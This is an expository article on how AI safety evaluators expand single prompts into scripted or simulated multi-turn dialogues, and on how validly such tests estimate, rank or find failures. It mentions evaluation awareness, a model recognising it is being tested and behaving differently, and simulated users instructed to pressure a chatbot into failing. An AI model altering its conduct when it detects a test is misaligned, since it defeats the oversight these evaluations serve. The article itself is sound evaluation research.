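# Synthetic multi-turn dialogues built from single prompts for AI safety testing, and the limits of their validity

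## What a synthetic multi-turn safety test is

A safety test for a language model sends the model user messages and checks whether its replies are acceptable. The simplest tests use one message with no earlier conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such tests for suicide and self-harm in 2025, with messages ranging from clearly concerning to ambiguous to harmless. But chatbot users often write several messages, and each new one depends on the chatbot's last reply. A synthetic multi-turn safety test is meant to cover these longer exchanges without recruiting people. The evaluator starts from a single message and has a language model write the user's later messages.

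A user might write that they have been feeling better and ask whether they can stop taking their antidepressant. A single-turn test has only one reply to judge, and a careful reply would probably raise what the message leaves out, such as which drug it is, how long the person has taken it, and whether the prescriber knows. In a conversation, such facts may come out later. The user may mention in their second message that they already stopped a week ago, or in their fourth that they have hardly slept since. By then, advice that was fine at the start may be bad.

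### The parts of a test

The question about the antidepressant is the *seed prompt*, the single user message from which the evaluator builds a longer dialogue. A *turn* is one message by the user or the assistant. The *target model* is the model whose safety the evaluator is testing, and the *history* is everything before the reply that the evaluator judges.

In a *scripted dialogue*, the evaluator fixes all the user turns after the seed before running the target model. In a *live simulation*, a language model called the *simulated user* writes each of these turns after reading the target model's last reply. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark of simulated users for maths tutoring and document writing, formalizes the live version with separate roles for the simulated user, the assistant and a rater. The simulated user draws its next message from a probability distribution that depends on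 information about the user, a message style and the conversation so far. For the antidepressant question, the information might be that the person stopped a week ago and has told nobody, and the style might be short messages in lower case.

A *judge*, which may be a person or another model, then labels a reply or a whole dialogue as safe or unsafe. The *failure rate* is the share labeled unsafe, and it can differ greatly between replies and dialogues. Suppose a target model fails on 2 percent of its replies, independently of what came before. About 13 percent of seven-reply dialogues will then contain at least one failure, even though the model is no more likely to fail on its seventh reply than on its first.

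*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for chatbots that play a companion character, has all these parts. Its simulated user receives a persona, a scenario, the category of harm under test and an instruction to put pressure on the target model. The target model receives only its own character description, the shared history and a fixed cue to respond, so its instructions don't reveal what is being tested. When the judge finds a dialogue unsafe, it must also identify the assistant turns that justify the label. *CompanionSafe* reports the share of unsafe dialogues at four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), with 1,300 dialogues at each. It generates new dialogues for each length, so the seven-turn dialogues are not continuations of the five-turn ones.

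### Why evaluators extend single prompts

One reason to test over several turns is that risk can build up during a conversation. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of nearly 250 sources, argues that small faults, such as a mistaken reference to something said earlier, can grow as context accumulates, so evaluators should follow the whole exchange. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes changes meant to help the chatbot notice subtle or evolving cues that a user is at risk. Anthropic discussed single-turn and multi-turn results separately for its Claude Opus 5 model. The model kept a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests. Its multi-turn behaviour was broadly in line with the previous model's, except that in some harm-reduction contexts its responses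 were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Models may also rank differently on single messages than in conversations.

Real conversations are the obvious material for a multi-turn test, but outside evaluators can rarely get them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), writing from inside OpenAI, point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that laboratories hold enormous numbers of conversations but usually cannot share them because they are private. The main public substitute they examine is WildChat, about a million conversations that users agreed to release between April 2023 and May 2024. About 67 percent of the conversations in their sample had two user turns or fewer, and 3 percent contained only a greeting, so WildChat has few examples of how a model handles, for instance, the fifth message about an antidepressant.

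Privacy also limits what researchers can publish when they collect new logs. *Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz et al., 2025) describes a trade-off between releasing as much interaction data as possible and keeping users anonymous; its own anonymized collection contains 160 search sessions. Live experiments with volunteers would avoid the shortage of logs, but they are expensive and expose people to a model not yet known to be safe.

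Even if every log were public, a recorded user's messages would still be replies to the model in use at the time. If a new target model tells the user to call their doctor where the old one told them to go ahead, the log doesn't show what that user would have written next. The test has to get that reply from another source, and a simulated user is one option.

### From rule-based users to self-talk

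Simulated users are much older than today's language models. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, trace them to work on information retrieval in the 1970s and to a 1997 paper on spoken dialogue systems. For a long time, the usual design used an agenda. The simulated user began with a goal, such as booking a restaurant table, and hand-written rules determined what it would say to pursue that goal. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey, explains that the agenda represented both the history and the user's state of mind, so simulating a user meant updating the agenda after each turn. Other researchers trained simulators on recorded dialogues, or combined the two methods. Much of this work served to train dialogue systems by trial and error, which takes more conversations than volunteers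 will sit through. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) notes that hand-written rules are not feasible for more complex tasks without an explicit agenda. A restaurant booking requires a date, a time and a number of guests, but a question about an antidepressant has no such fixed list of details to work through.

With large language models, simulating a user no longer requires rules. In 2023 the Baize and UltraChat projects expanded seed questions into training data for chat models by having a language model write both the user's and the assistant's messages. *TurnWise* (2026), a study of the gap between models' single-turn and multi-turn abilities, calls this kind of method "self-talk" and lists keeping track of the dialogue and sticking to the user's goal among the known difficulties of simulating users. According to *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues,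 2026), evaluators now use the same technique to check updated assistants and to run stress tests that would be infeasible with human participants. The paper also warns that a bare instruction to act as a user often produces wordy and overly cooperative messages. Training dialogues only need to help a model learn, even if no real person would have written them, but a test is meant to predict what will happen with real people. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) therefore judges a simulator ultimately by how well it predicts a system's performance with real users.

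### The probability of a dialogue

It helps to write down what a simulated user replaces. Let $u_1$ be the seed prompt, $a_1$ the target model's first reply, $u_2$ the user's next message, and so on. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, use a standard decomposition, in which the probability of a whole dialogue is a product of one factor for each message:

$$P(\text{dialogue}) = P(u_1)\;\pi(a_1 \mid u_1)\;P(u_2 \mid u_1, a_1)\;\pi(a_2 \mid u_1, a_1, u_2)\cdots$$

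Each factor written $\pi$ is the probability that the target model gives this reply after this history. The factors written $P$ describe the user. $P(u_1)$ is the probability that a user opens with this seed, and each later $P$ factor is the probability of the user's next message given everything said so far.

A synthetic test leaves the $\pi$ factors alone, since the real target model writes the replies. For every user turn after the seed it puts a simulated probability, $P_{\text{sim}}$, in place of $P$. Now divide the probability of a dialogue in real use by its probability in the test, for a given seed. The target model's factors cancel, and what remains is

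$$\frac{P(u_2 \mid u_1, a_1)}{P_{\text{sim}}(u_2 \mid u_1, a_1)} \times \frac{P(u_3 \mid u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2)}{P_{\text{sim}}(u_3 \mid u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2)} \times \cdots$$

If every ratio equals one, the test produces each dialogue as often as real users would. Otherwise, the errors multiply. For example, if the simulated user is twice as likely as a real one to write each of four follow-up messages, the resulting dialogue is sixteen times as common in the test as in real use, even though no single message looks very odd.

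The cancellation depends on how the evaluator instructs the simulated user. Instructions may specify traits settled before the conversation starts, such as impatience or a reluctance to see doctors. But an instruction that the user must end the conversation by stopping the drug against advice also implies something about how persuasive the assistant was. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the target model's factors then no longer cancel in general, because the outcome is evidence about the replies that led to it.

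A scripted dialogue is an extreme case of the same replacement. A real user's next message would depend on the target model's reply, but the scripted message is the same whatever the model says.

The failure rate is the average of the judge's labels over all possible dialogues, each weighted by its probability. (The formula does not account for the judge's own mistakes, which are a separate source of error.) An unrealistic simulated user therefore distorts the result only if replacing real users with it moves probability between dialogues that the judge would pass and dialogues that it would fail. A simulated patient who spells better than real patients may not distort the result if the target model answers the same way regardless of spelling. A simulated patient who mentions a past relapse in the second message could distort it a lot if real patients tend not to mention this until someone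 asks. The target model would never have to ask, so the test would miss its failure to do so.

### Finding failures, ranking models, estimating frequency

How much realism a test needs depends on what the evaluator wants to do with the result.

Finding failures demands the least of a synthetic dialogue. One dialogue is enough to show that the target model *can* go wrong in a certain way, as long as a real user might plausibly have written the user's side. The simulated user can be far more insistent than the average person, and *CompanionSafe*, with its explicit instructions to apply pressure, is built for this purpose. The dialogue can also be rare. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, list stress-testing a model in situations that are very unlikely to occur in use among the goals of ordinary safety evaluations. A search that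 finds no failure is much weaker evidence, since the simulated user may never have said the thing that would have exposed one.

To rank models, an evaluator needs their failure rates to fall in the same order as they would with real users. The rates themselves can be badly wrong if the simulated user makes every model look worse to a similar degree. The ranking can be wrong when the simulated user's errors favour one model over another. Suppose one model answers the antidepressant question carefully but gives in when the user objects, while another is a little careless at first but then holds firm. A simulated user who accepts every first answer will put the first model ahead. Real users do object, so with them the order might be reversed.

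Some evidence suggests that model rankings can hold up even when the test conversations are far from realistic. Sheahan and Carroll had models write new responses to WildChat conversations and compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic multi-turn audits. For the 11 models that appeared in both, 53 of the 55 possible pairs came out in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are not sure how to interpret this agreement. Both methods may be measuring general differences in model quality, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri is designed to provoke.

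Estimating how often failures occur in real use is the most demanding task, because the rate itself must be accurate. Bernard and Balog give the example of two assistants that score 0.1 and 0.2 with real users. With one simulated user they score 0.05 and 0.8, and with another they score 0.15 and 0.25. Both simulated users rank the assistants correctly, but only the second is useful for predicting performance. Bernard and Balog therefore require the simulated score to be within a chosen tolerance of the real one. Meeting this requirement also guarantees the correct ranking if the two assistants' scores differ by more than twice the tolerance.

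An estimate of how often a failure occurs depends on the seed prompts as well as the follow-up turns. The evaluator's choice of seeds determines $P(u_1)$ in a test, and real users may ask about antidepressants much more or much less often than the test does. Williams and colleagues give this as one reason why most evaluations are a poor guide to how often a failure will happen after release: their prompts are a deliberately unrepresentative sample of possible inputs. They also cite narrow coverage and *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. They propose starting from real conversations and regenerating the next reply.

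A simulated user that behaves more like real users can still give a worse estimate of how often an outcome occurs. Bernard and Balog compared simulated users, which differed in patience and attitude, with the users in five collections of recorded dialogues, and measured success at a task rather than safety. In one collection, an impatient and critical simulated user matched the recorded behaviour better than an impatient and positive one on both of their similarity measures. Yet its estimate of the success rate was off by about 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.20 for the other. The experiment was artificial because a formula assigned the success labels, with weights that Bernard and Balog call somewhat arbitrary, so the result doesn't show how common such reversals are. Since they can happen, evaluators who want a frequency have to compare the simulated and real rates directly,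 however natural the simulated messages look.

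## Writing the follow-up turns in advance

A language model, here called the generator, usually writes the user turns of a scripted dialogue. The evaluator can read and correct the stored script, then reuse it on the next model. The process has six steps: choose the seed, instruct the generator, produce the turns, filter them, fill in the assistant's side, and judge the last reply or all of them.

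### From seed to script

The choice of seeds determines which harms the test covers. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CoSafe*, an early test of this kind, from 100 harmful prompts in each of the 14 categories of BeaverTails, a published collection. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) built *DailySafe* to test everyday requests, which often come with photographs. They started from topics in real conversations and looked up a documented hazard for each. Before generating any messages, they wrote down the user's legitimate goal, the risk, and the conditions under which the risk arises. For the antidepressant question, the goal is to stop a medicine that no longer seems necessary. The risk is withdrawal symptoms or a relapse, and it arises if the person stops abruptly without telling the prescriber. The early messages then have to establish those conditions while the final request still sounds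 routine.

The generator's instructions also need to describe a good dialogue. *UniGuard* (2026) generates conversations to train guardrails (models that screen content for safety). Its instructions require the conversation to be natural and consistent, the assistant to sound like an ordinary helpful assistant, and the safety label to depend on the whole conversation. The last requirement matters most for a test, because the other turns add nothing if the user's opening message already determines the label.

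A generator's own safety training can interfere with writing the dialogues. Yu and colleagues had to rework by hand the prompts that triggered GPT-4's safety mechanisms. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that apply a written policy, used Grok-4.1 partly because it completed a high share of safety-sensitive scenarios in pilot runs. The generator can also write refusals into the assistant's lines. In *SafeMT*, another test with images, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) warn that these refusals may remind the target model of its own safety rules. They edited the refusals by hand, which took a lot of work.

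After running the dialogue, the evaluator has to decide which replies to score. Yu and colleagues judged only the reply to the final question. Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDialBench*, scored every reply from 1 to 10 and used the lowest as the dialogue's score, reasoning that a single bad reply can undermine the whole conversation. Judging only the last reply takes less work, but it misses bad advice in earlier replies if the last one doesn't repeat it.

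A judge assessing every reply may be biased by hindsight. Suppose the antidepressant user reveals in their third message that they stopped taking the drug a week ago. A judge who has read the whole dialogue might mark down the first reply for ignoring this, although the target model couldn't have known it. Deng and colleagues therefore have the judge assess each reply on the evidence available at that turn. They count a dialogue as safe only if the model never gives unsafe guidance and, once there is enough evidence of the risk, deals with it through more than a generic warning.

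### Four ways to expand one question

A writer can make the last question depend on earlier turns. The user might first mention that they have taken sertraline since the spring, then ask what it does, and finally write, "I feel fine now. Can I just stop it?" The word "it" is an example of *coreference*, in which an expression gets its meaning from something mentioned elsewhere. The target model has to connect "it" to sertraline to recognize the risk of stopping.

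Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,400 prompts in this way for about $400, or 29 cents each. They then tested five small open models on the original prompts and on the three-turn dialogues, using a classifier to label the replies. The share of harmful replies rose for three models and fell for two. For Llama 2 it rose from 14.5 to 39.4 percent, and for Llama 3 it fell from 34.9 to 11 percent. These models are long out of date, but the opposite results still show that a rewritten dialogue is not simply a harder version of its seed. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra context sometimes helped a model avoid an unsafe reply, and that Llama 3 also refused more often.

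**Adding questions before the seed.** *TurnWise* keeps the seed unchanged as the last message. The generator writes the earlier user turns from the seed, each independently of the others. The design follows two habits its researchers noticed while reading more than 200 real conversations. Some users keep reworking a request until they like the result, and others explore a topic. To imitate a dissatisfied user, the generator paraphrases the seed. The antidepressant user would ask whether they still need their tablets now that they feel well, rephrase the question, and then send the seed. To imitate an exploring user, the generator writes related questions, such as how antidepressants work and how long people usually take them.

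Because the generator never builds on its own earlier turns, the conversation can't drift off topic. The method also removes the need to run a simulated user. Its weakness is most obvious when a follow-up paraphrases the first question. A real user who asks again is reacting to something in the answer, but the scripted user asks again even if the first answer was excellent.

*TurnWise* uses these stacked dialogues as training data. This improved the trained model's multi-turn performance, but it isn't evidence that people write this way. The unchanged seed is useful for testing because an evaluator can compare the target model's replies to the same question with and without the preceding turns. *TurnWise* includes a benchmark, TurnWiseEval, that compares the quality of replies in this way. It takes instructions from an existing single-turn test and adds earlier turns to make conversations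 of up to eight user turns. A judge then compares the final reply with a reply to the instruction alone. A safety version would label both replies safe or unsafe. Even then, the earlier turns may change what the seed means. Someone who asks three times whether they can stop their medication may be looking for permission, and a good reply might take that into account.

**Splitting a complete request into pieces.** The evaluator starts with a long, detailed message and divides it across several turns. For example, the user might write that they have taken 50 mg of sertraline for eight months, feel better, haven't spoken to their doctor, and want to know whether they can stop this week. In the split version, they open with "Can I stop my antidepressant?" and then mention one at a time the drug, the dose, how long they have taken it, that they haven't spoken to their doctor, and when they want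 to stop.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, define when such a split is valid. They describe a request $q$ by its main intent $\mathcal{I}$ and the clarifications $c_1, \dots, c_m$ that a correct answer needs:

$$I(q) = [\mathcal{I}, (c_1, \dots, c_m)]$$

The pieces $s_1, \dots, s_k$ together form a new request $q'$, and the split preserves the information if $I(q') = I(q)$. The split must also meet four other conditions: the first piece states the intent, the others make sense in any order, each piece carries as little information as possible, and the wording stays close to the original. A language model produces the pieces by cutting the request into segments and rewriting them as conversational messages. An automatic test then discards splits that seem to have lost information, and two of the researchers review the rest.

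Laban and colleagues fix the pieces in advance, but a small language model selects which piece to reveal next during the conversation and rephrases it to fit, so their method is partly a live simulation. A fully scripted version could also fix the order, since the pieces make sense in any order.

On six ordinary tasks, such as writing code and solving maths problems, 15 models scored on average 39 percent lower when the information arrived in pieces over several turns. To test whether the rewording caused the drop, Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces as a list in a single message. The models then kept about 95 percent of their original score, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over turns. A safety test can use the same control. When Deng and colleagues merged each dialogue's user messages and images into one request, the share of safe dialogues rose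 for some models and fell by up to 10.8 percentage points for others.

Zhu and colleagues began with 2,000 harmful queries, each paired with an image, and had three commercial models expand every query into dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns. This gave them 8,000 dialogues, in which each query appears in four dialogues of different lengths. The antidepressant example would have one message before the question about stopping in the two-turn version and seven in the eight-turn version.

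However, the messages added to lengthen a dialogue can also change the case being tested. If the seven earlier messages mention poor sleep, a stressful job and a previous relapse, the eight-turn version is a more dangerous case as well as a longer one. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of length could fill the earlier turns with small talk irrelevant to the answer, but then the test covers only conversations in which the earlier turns don't matter.

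### Has the question changed?

All of these methods can produce *semantic drift*, a change in what the user is asking, or in how risky it is, as the generator expands the seed. An antidepressant dialogue might end with a different question, such as whether it is normal to feel better after a few months. It might also end with the original question unchanged, but after the user has mentioned that their doctor has already given them a schedule for reducing the dose, which removes most of the risk.

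*DailySafe* adds facts on purpose to test whether a model notices a risk as it emerges, so the seed alone is no longer a fair baseline. If the single message is harmless and the full dialogue describes someone in withdrawal, a higher failure rate on the dialogue doesn't show that conversation makes the model less safe.

Researchers usually measure drift by having people read a sample of the dialogues. Yu and colleagues checked 50 of theirs and found 3 (6 percent) in which the final question had changed its meaning or lost some of its risk. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide. If they chose the dialogues at random, it runs from roughly 2 to 16 percent, or about 30 to 230 of the 1,400 items.

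Even a rough estimate of the drift rate limits how much of a change in the failure rate drift could explain. If a share $d$ of the dialogues has drifted, and drift affects only the replies in those dialogues, it can change the failure rate by at most $d$. Even a drift rate of 16 percent therefore could not fully explain Llama 3's fall of about 24 percentage points in *CoSafe*. It could explain the other fall, Mistral's, which was only 1.3 points.

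In *SafeMT*, reviewers read 200 dialogues of each length and judged 84.6 percent of them to be reasonable and still potentially risky. Zhu and colleagues report only a single figure for all lengths, but the remaining 15.4 percent may be concentrated in the long dialogues, where the generator has more chances to make mistakes. Between four and eight turns, the failure rate changed by less than ten percentage points for 16 of the 17 models tested. An uneven spread of bad dialogues could produce part of a change that size, or hide part of a larger one.

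Language models can help check conversations for faults. For TurnWiseEval, GPT-4.1 flagged 64 turns in 38 conversations as incoherent or otherwise defective. Researchers then reviewed every flagged turn, rewriting 22 and removing 39. This takes much less work than reading everything, but it relies on the model to find the faults. The researchers also read a random sample of 100 finished conversations, which gives some protection against faults the model missed.

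Laban and colleagues' automatic test measures drift by its effect on a model's answers. A model attempts the original request, the joined pieces, and the joined pieces in shuffled order, ten times each. The split passes if both joined versions reach at least 80 percent of the original's score. This test would catch a missing detail that a reader might overlook, because the model gets the answer wrong without that detail.

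The same test is hard to use for safety. A maths problem has a correct answer, so a loss of information lowers the score. The closest equivalent for a safety seed is to compare the failure rates on the original message and on the joined pieces. But if a model fails 2 percent of the time, ten attempts will contain no failures in about 82 percent of cases, so the comparison provides almost no information about that seed. Pooling many seeds would reveal drift on average but not which dialogues to fix, so for rare failures someone still has to read the dialogues.

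### Who writes the assistant's earlier replies

The conversation history must contain some reply to each of a script's first three messages before the target model can answer the fourth.

One choice is to store replies from another model. TurnWiseEval uses replies by GPT-4, so every model under test receives the same history. SafeDialBench also supplies stored dialogues as context. People wrote its user turns while talking to GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. Cao and colleagues used three models so that the quirks of one wouldn't shape the whole benchmark.

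The drawback is that the target model may be tested on a conversation it would never have had. Suppose the stored first reply tells the antidepressant user that stopping is fine if they feel well. A careful target model would not have written this, but the history presents it as the model's own words. The test then measures whether the model contradicts the earlier advice or goes along with it. That may be worth knowing, but it differs from how often the model gives bad advice when it handles the conversation from the start.

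Stored replies also mean that the target model's factors $\pi$ no longer cancel. When another model with reply probabilities $\pi_{\text{other}}$ has written the earlier replies, the ratio of a dialogue's probability in real use to its probability in the test contains an extra factor for each of them, starting with

$$\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid u_1)}{\pi_{\text{other}}(a_1 \mid u_1)}.$$

If the target model would give that first reply in 1 of 100 conversations and the other model gives it in 1 of 2, the factor is 1/50. The test presents this history fifty times as often as real use would, however realistic the user's messages are. Editing by hand can add to the problem, as it did when Zhu and colleagues removed refusals from the generated replies. The edited histories showed an assistant more willing to help than the models that wrote the replies.

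How much the history matters depends on the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, took about 3,000 finished conversations on ordinary tasks, kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual results changed much more. Four of the five models improved, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149, so changing the history can alter a ranking of models. On tasks with a right or wrong result, about half of the failures became successes and 15 percent of the successes became failures. Some of these reversals are probably noise, since in a related experiment only 43 of 60 selected changes had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

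*TurnWise* gives a more reassuring result. It replaced the GPT-4 replies in the history with weaker ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo and tested six differently trained versions of one model. All six stayed in the same order when measured against a fixed reference model. When each version was compared with its own single-turn replies, only the top two, whose scores were very close, changed places. Replies from a weaker model are also a more realistic substitute than a row of acknowledgements. But closely related models may react to a history in similar ways, and neither experiment measured safety.

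The alternative is to let the target model write its own replies as the script proceeds, as Deng and colleagues do. Every model gets the same user messages in the same order, without access to later ones, and its own answers stay in the history. The result then depends again on the target model's own probabilities of giving those answers, but the next scripted message may not fit the model's last reply.

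### When the script no longer fits

Suppose the generator wrote "Is it safe to do that this weekend?" as the next user message, on the assumption that the assistant would suggest halving the dose. If the target model instead told the user to phone their pharmacist, "that" refers to the phone call, and the model can correctly say yes. A judge whose notes require a warning about changing the dose may then label this harmless reply unsafe.

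In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in question answering. They used recorded conversations in which one person asked about a passage of text and another answered. When they replaced the recorded answers with a model's own, 23 percent of the questions became invalid. Of the invalid questions, 44 percent contained a pronoun or phrase that no longer referred to anything, and 39 percent didn't fit the flow of the conversation. The remaining 17 percent could still be answered, but the correct answer had changed, as in the pharmacist example.

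The same study suggests that the history should contain each model's own answers rather than the recorded ones. The researchers had people hold 1,446 new conversations with four models and compared the accuracy of the models' answers with their automatic scores. With the recorded answers in the history, a model called GraphFlow scored higher than a simpler baseline, although it was less accurate with people. With each model's own answers in the history, the automatic scores ranked all four models in the same order as the human conversations did, even though some questions no longer fit the conversation. This is modest evidence, because the study tested only four models and the two that changed places were less than two percentage points apart. The models also belong to an older generation that could only copy answers out of a passage.

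A careful writer can prevent some of the breakage. In TurnWiseEval each user turn is self-contained, so it makes sense after almost any reply. In a *CoSafe*-style dialogue, the evaluator can make sure that "it" always refers to something the user mentioned, such as the drug, and never to the assistant's advice. Li and colleagues also tried an automatic repair, in which a program looks for questions whose pronouns no longer refer to the original thing and replaces those pronouns with its name. Only 72 percent of the questions it flagged were invalid, and it found 72 percent of all the invalid questions.

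A scripted user can't react to what the model says. If the model asks which drug the person takes, the next message may ignore the question, in which case the test can't show what the model would have done with the answer. Fixing this requires user turns that adapt to the model's replies.

Writing the follow-up turns in advance keeps the test the same from one model to the next. With a stored history, the whole input is identical for every model. If each model keeps its own replies, the user's side is still identical. Either way, no model can do worse because its simulated user pushed harder. Deng and colleagues ran each of their 16 models three times, and the standard deviation of the share of safe dialogues never exceeded 3.6 percentage points, while the shares themselves ranged from 2.9 to 92.7 percent. A fixed script also makes human review practical, because people need to check the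 user turns only once. *DailySafe* has just 195 dialogues, and reviewers screened them for plausible conversations, documented hazards and consistency between turns.

These advantages matter most when the evaluator wants to compare two versions of a model or check months later whether a fault has come back. They help much less with estimating how often failures happen in use.

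## Generating follow-up turns with a simulated user

In a live simulation, the user can answer when the target model asks which antidepressant they take.

### The loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. The evaluator's program sends the seed prompt to the target model.
2. The target model replies. It has only its own instructions and the history to go on.
3. The program checks a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of replies. If the rule applies, the dialogue ends and goes to the judge.
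4. Otherwise the simulated user reads the history and its private instructions, which the target model never sees, and writes the next message. The program then returns to step 2.

The private instructions describe one kind of user, so a test usually needs many versions of them. If $F(z)$ is the failure rate with instructions $z$, and a share $w(z)$ of the dialogues uses those instructions, the overall failure rate is

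$$F = \sum_z w(z)\,F(z).$$

The evaluator chooses how much each kind of simulated user counts toward the average result. If a test includes thirty kinds in equal numbers, each kind counts equally, even if some are very rare among real users.

Suppose two sets of instructions for the simulated user share the seed prompt "I've been feeling better lately. Can I stop taking my antidepressant?" In one, the user is Marek, who stopped his tablets a week ago and has told nobody. He types short messages in lower case and answers questions but volunteers nothing. In the other, the user is Ruth, who still takes a tablet every morning, sees her doctor next month and is anxious to do things properly.

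The target model replies that stopping suddenly can cause problems, and asks which drug it is and how long the user has taken it. Marek's second message is "sertraline, since spring. been fine all week". Ruth's second message gives the drug, the dose and the month she started, and asks whether she should wait for her appointment. The target model tells her to wait, so she thanks it and says goodbye in her third message.

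Marek's third message depends on whether the target model follows up on "all week". If it asks whether he is still taking the tablets, he writes that he quit last Tuesday and keeps getting dizzy. If it instead explains how people usually reduce a dose, he writes "ok so its fine then" and never mentions that he has already stopped.

### What goes into the private instructions

A simulated user can have very little personality. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests how often chatbots present themselves as human, for instance by claiming emotions or a childhood. Its simulated user has only an ordinary goal, such as planning a trip or recovering from burnout, and keeps the conversation on its opening question.

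In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) used much more specific profiles to test how chatbots treat people with mental-health problems. They combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or playing down symptoms. Three psychiatrists wrote the resulting 30 profiles.

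These profiles stay the same throughout a dialogue, although a vulnerable person's state may change as they talk. *SimAI* (2026) tries to capture this change with psychological network models, in which a person's symptoms and states influence one another. It ran prolonged conversations between 42 users simulated this way and three chatbots, as a complement to having psychologists play vulnerable users. It leaves open whether the findings would hold with psychologists in that role or in natural conversations.

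The instructions should also limit what the simulated user knows. The language model playing Marek has probably learned that stopping sertraline can cause dizziness. If Marek mentions this, he gives the target model the answer, so the instructions might specify that he blames the dizziness on a bad night's sleep.

Evaluators must also decide whether to tell the simulated user the purpose of the test. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the conversation to theirs as non-adversarial. Weilnhammer and colleagues reveal the purpose. Each profile in their paper's supplement names the failure under test, such as going along with a user who plays down serious symptoms. They also instruct the simulated user to plan messages likely to produce a safety violation. It can adjust its approach whenever the target model responds well, which a real person with depression would have no reason to do.

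Style instructions are mostly meant to keep the simulated user from sounding like an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues tried several versions. They had trouble getting informal messages without forced slang, and the simulated user tended to flatter the target model and agree with it too much. Their final instructions specify brief messages that vary between questions, statements and observations, with no lists or emojis. Researchers need to measure whether such instructions make the messages resemble real ones.

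The stopping rule determines whether the simulated user can leave early. Ibrahim and colleagues run every dialogue for five exchanges, each a user message and a reply. Real users leave when they have their answer or lose patience. If a third of the remaining users left after each reply, only about 20 percent would send a fifth message, whereas every simulated user does, so the fifth reply would count about five times as much in the test as in real use. Letting the simulated user say goodbye, as Ruth does, avoids this problem only if it leaves about as often as real users would.

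Finally, the target model should not detect that it is being tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues tell their simulated user never to mention its instructions or the evaluation, and they report finding no dialogue in which the target model recognized the audit. This is some evidence that the simulated user did not openly reveal the test, but evaluation awareness may not appear in a model's output.

### Everyday conversation

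Ibrahim and colleagues wrote 120 opening questions by hand and had Gemini 1.5 Pro adapt each one to eight everyday scenarios, which gave 960 opening messages. A question about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity, for example, became part of a message about feeling burnt out. Gemini 1.5 Pro also played the user in conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and another copy of itself. Each target model produced 4,800 replies. Three judge models labelled these for 13 human-like behaviours, and a program counted a fourteenth, the use of first-person pronouns.

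All four models, which are now old, had similar profiles. They often expressed empathy or validated the user's feelings, and often wrote "I". For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances in a dialogue came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed many of them.

However, this doesn't show that the behaviours become more likely as a conversation goes on. Suppose a behaviour has the same probability $p$ in each of five replies. Among the dialogues in which it occurs at all, the share where it first occurs in the opening reply is

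$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^5}.$$

With $p$ at 10 percent, this share is about 24 percent, so 76 percent of first appearances come later even though no effect has built up across turns. The share stays below half for any $p$ under about 48 percent.

Pairs of consecutive replies give better evidence that human-like behaviours build up over a dialogue. A reply was more likely to contain such a behaviour if the previous reply did. But the simulated user may be partly responsible, because its instructions keep it on its opening question. If it asks about the chatbot's childhood and keeps returning to the subject, it will get several replies about it, whether or not the first answer influenced the second.

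The researchers repeated part of the test with different simulated users. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each played the user in conversations with GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In another experiment, GPT-4o responded to a user seeking emotional support and to a sceptical user who challenged its advice. The frequencies of individual behaviours changed, but the order of the four broad categories did not, with relationship-building always the most common and claims to have a body the rarest. This supports the general description of how these chatbots behave, but gives weaker support to comparisons between models, because the tests checked the order of behaviours within a model and included only one or two models at a time.

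In the human study, 1,101 participants each talked for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had instructed one version to show many human-like behaviours and the other to show few. Participants rated the first version as more human-like, averaging 4 against 3.25 on a five-point scale. They also described it afterwards in slightly more human terms, according to an automatic measure of their wording.

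These results show that the behaviours counted in the simulation affect how people see a chatbot, but they are less informative about the simulated user. The two versions were designed to differ, so almost any reasonable set of test dialogues might have distinguished them. A test of the simulated user would compare how often the same chatbot shows each behaviour with real and simulated participants. Ibrahim and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate 290 of the simulated dialogues, and the simulated user scored 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, against 3.47 for the chatbots. These ratings measure how human the messages sound, and provide little evidence about whether real people would have sent them at that point in the conversation.

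### Vulnerable users and deliberate pressure

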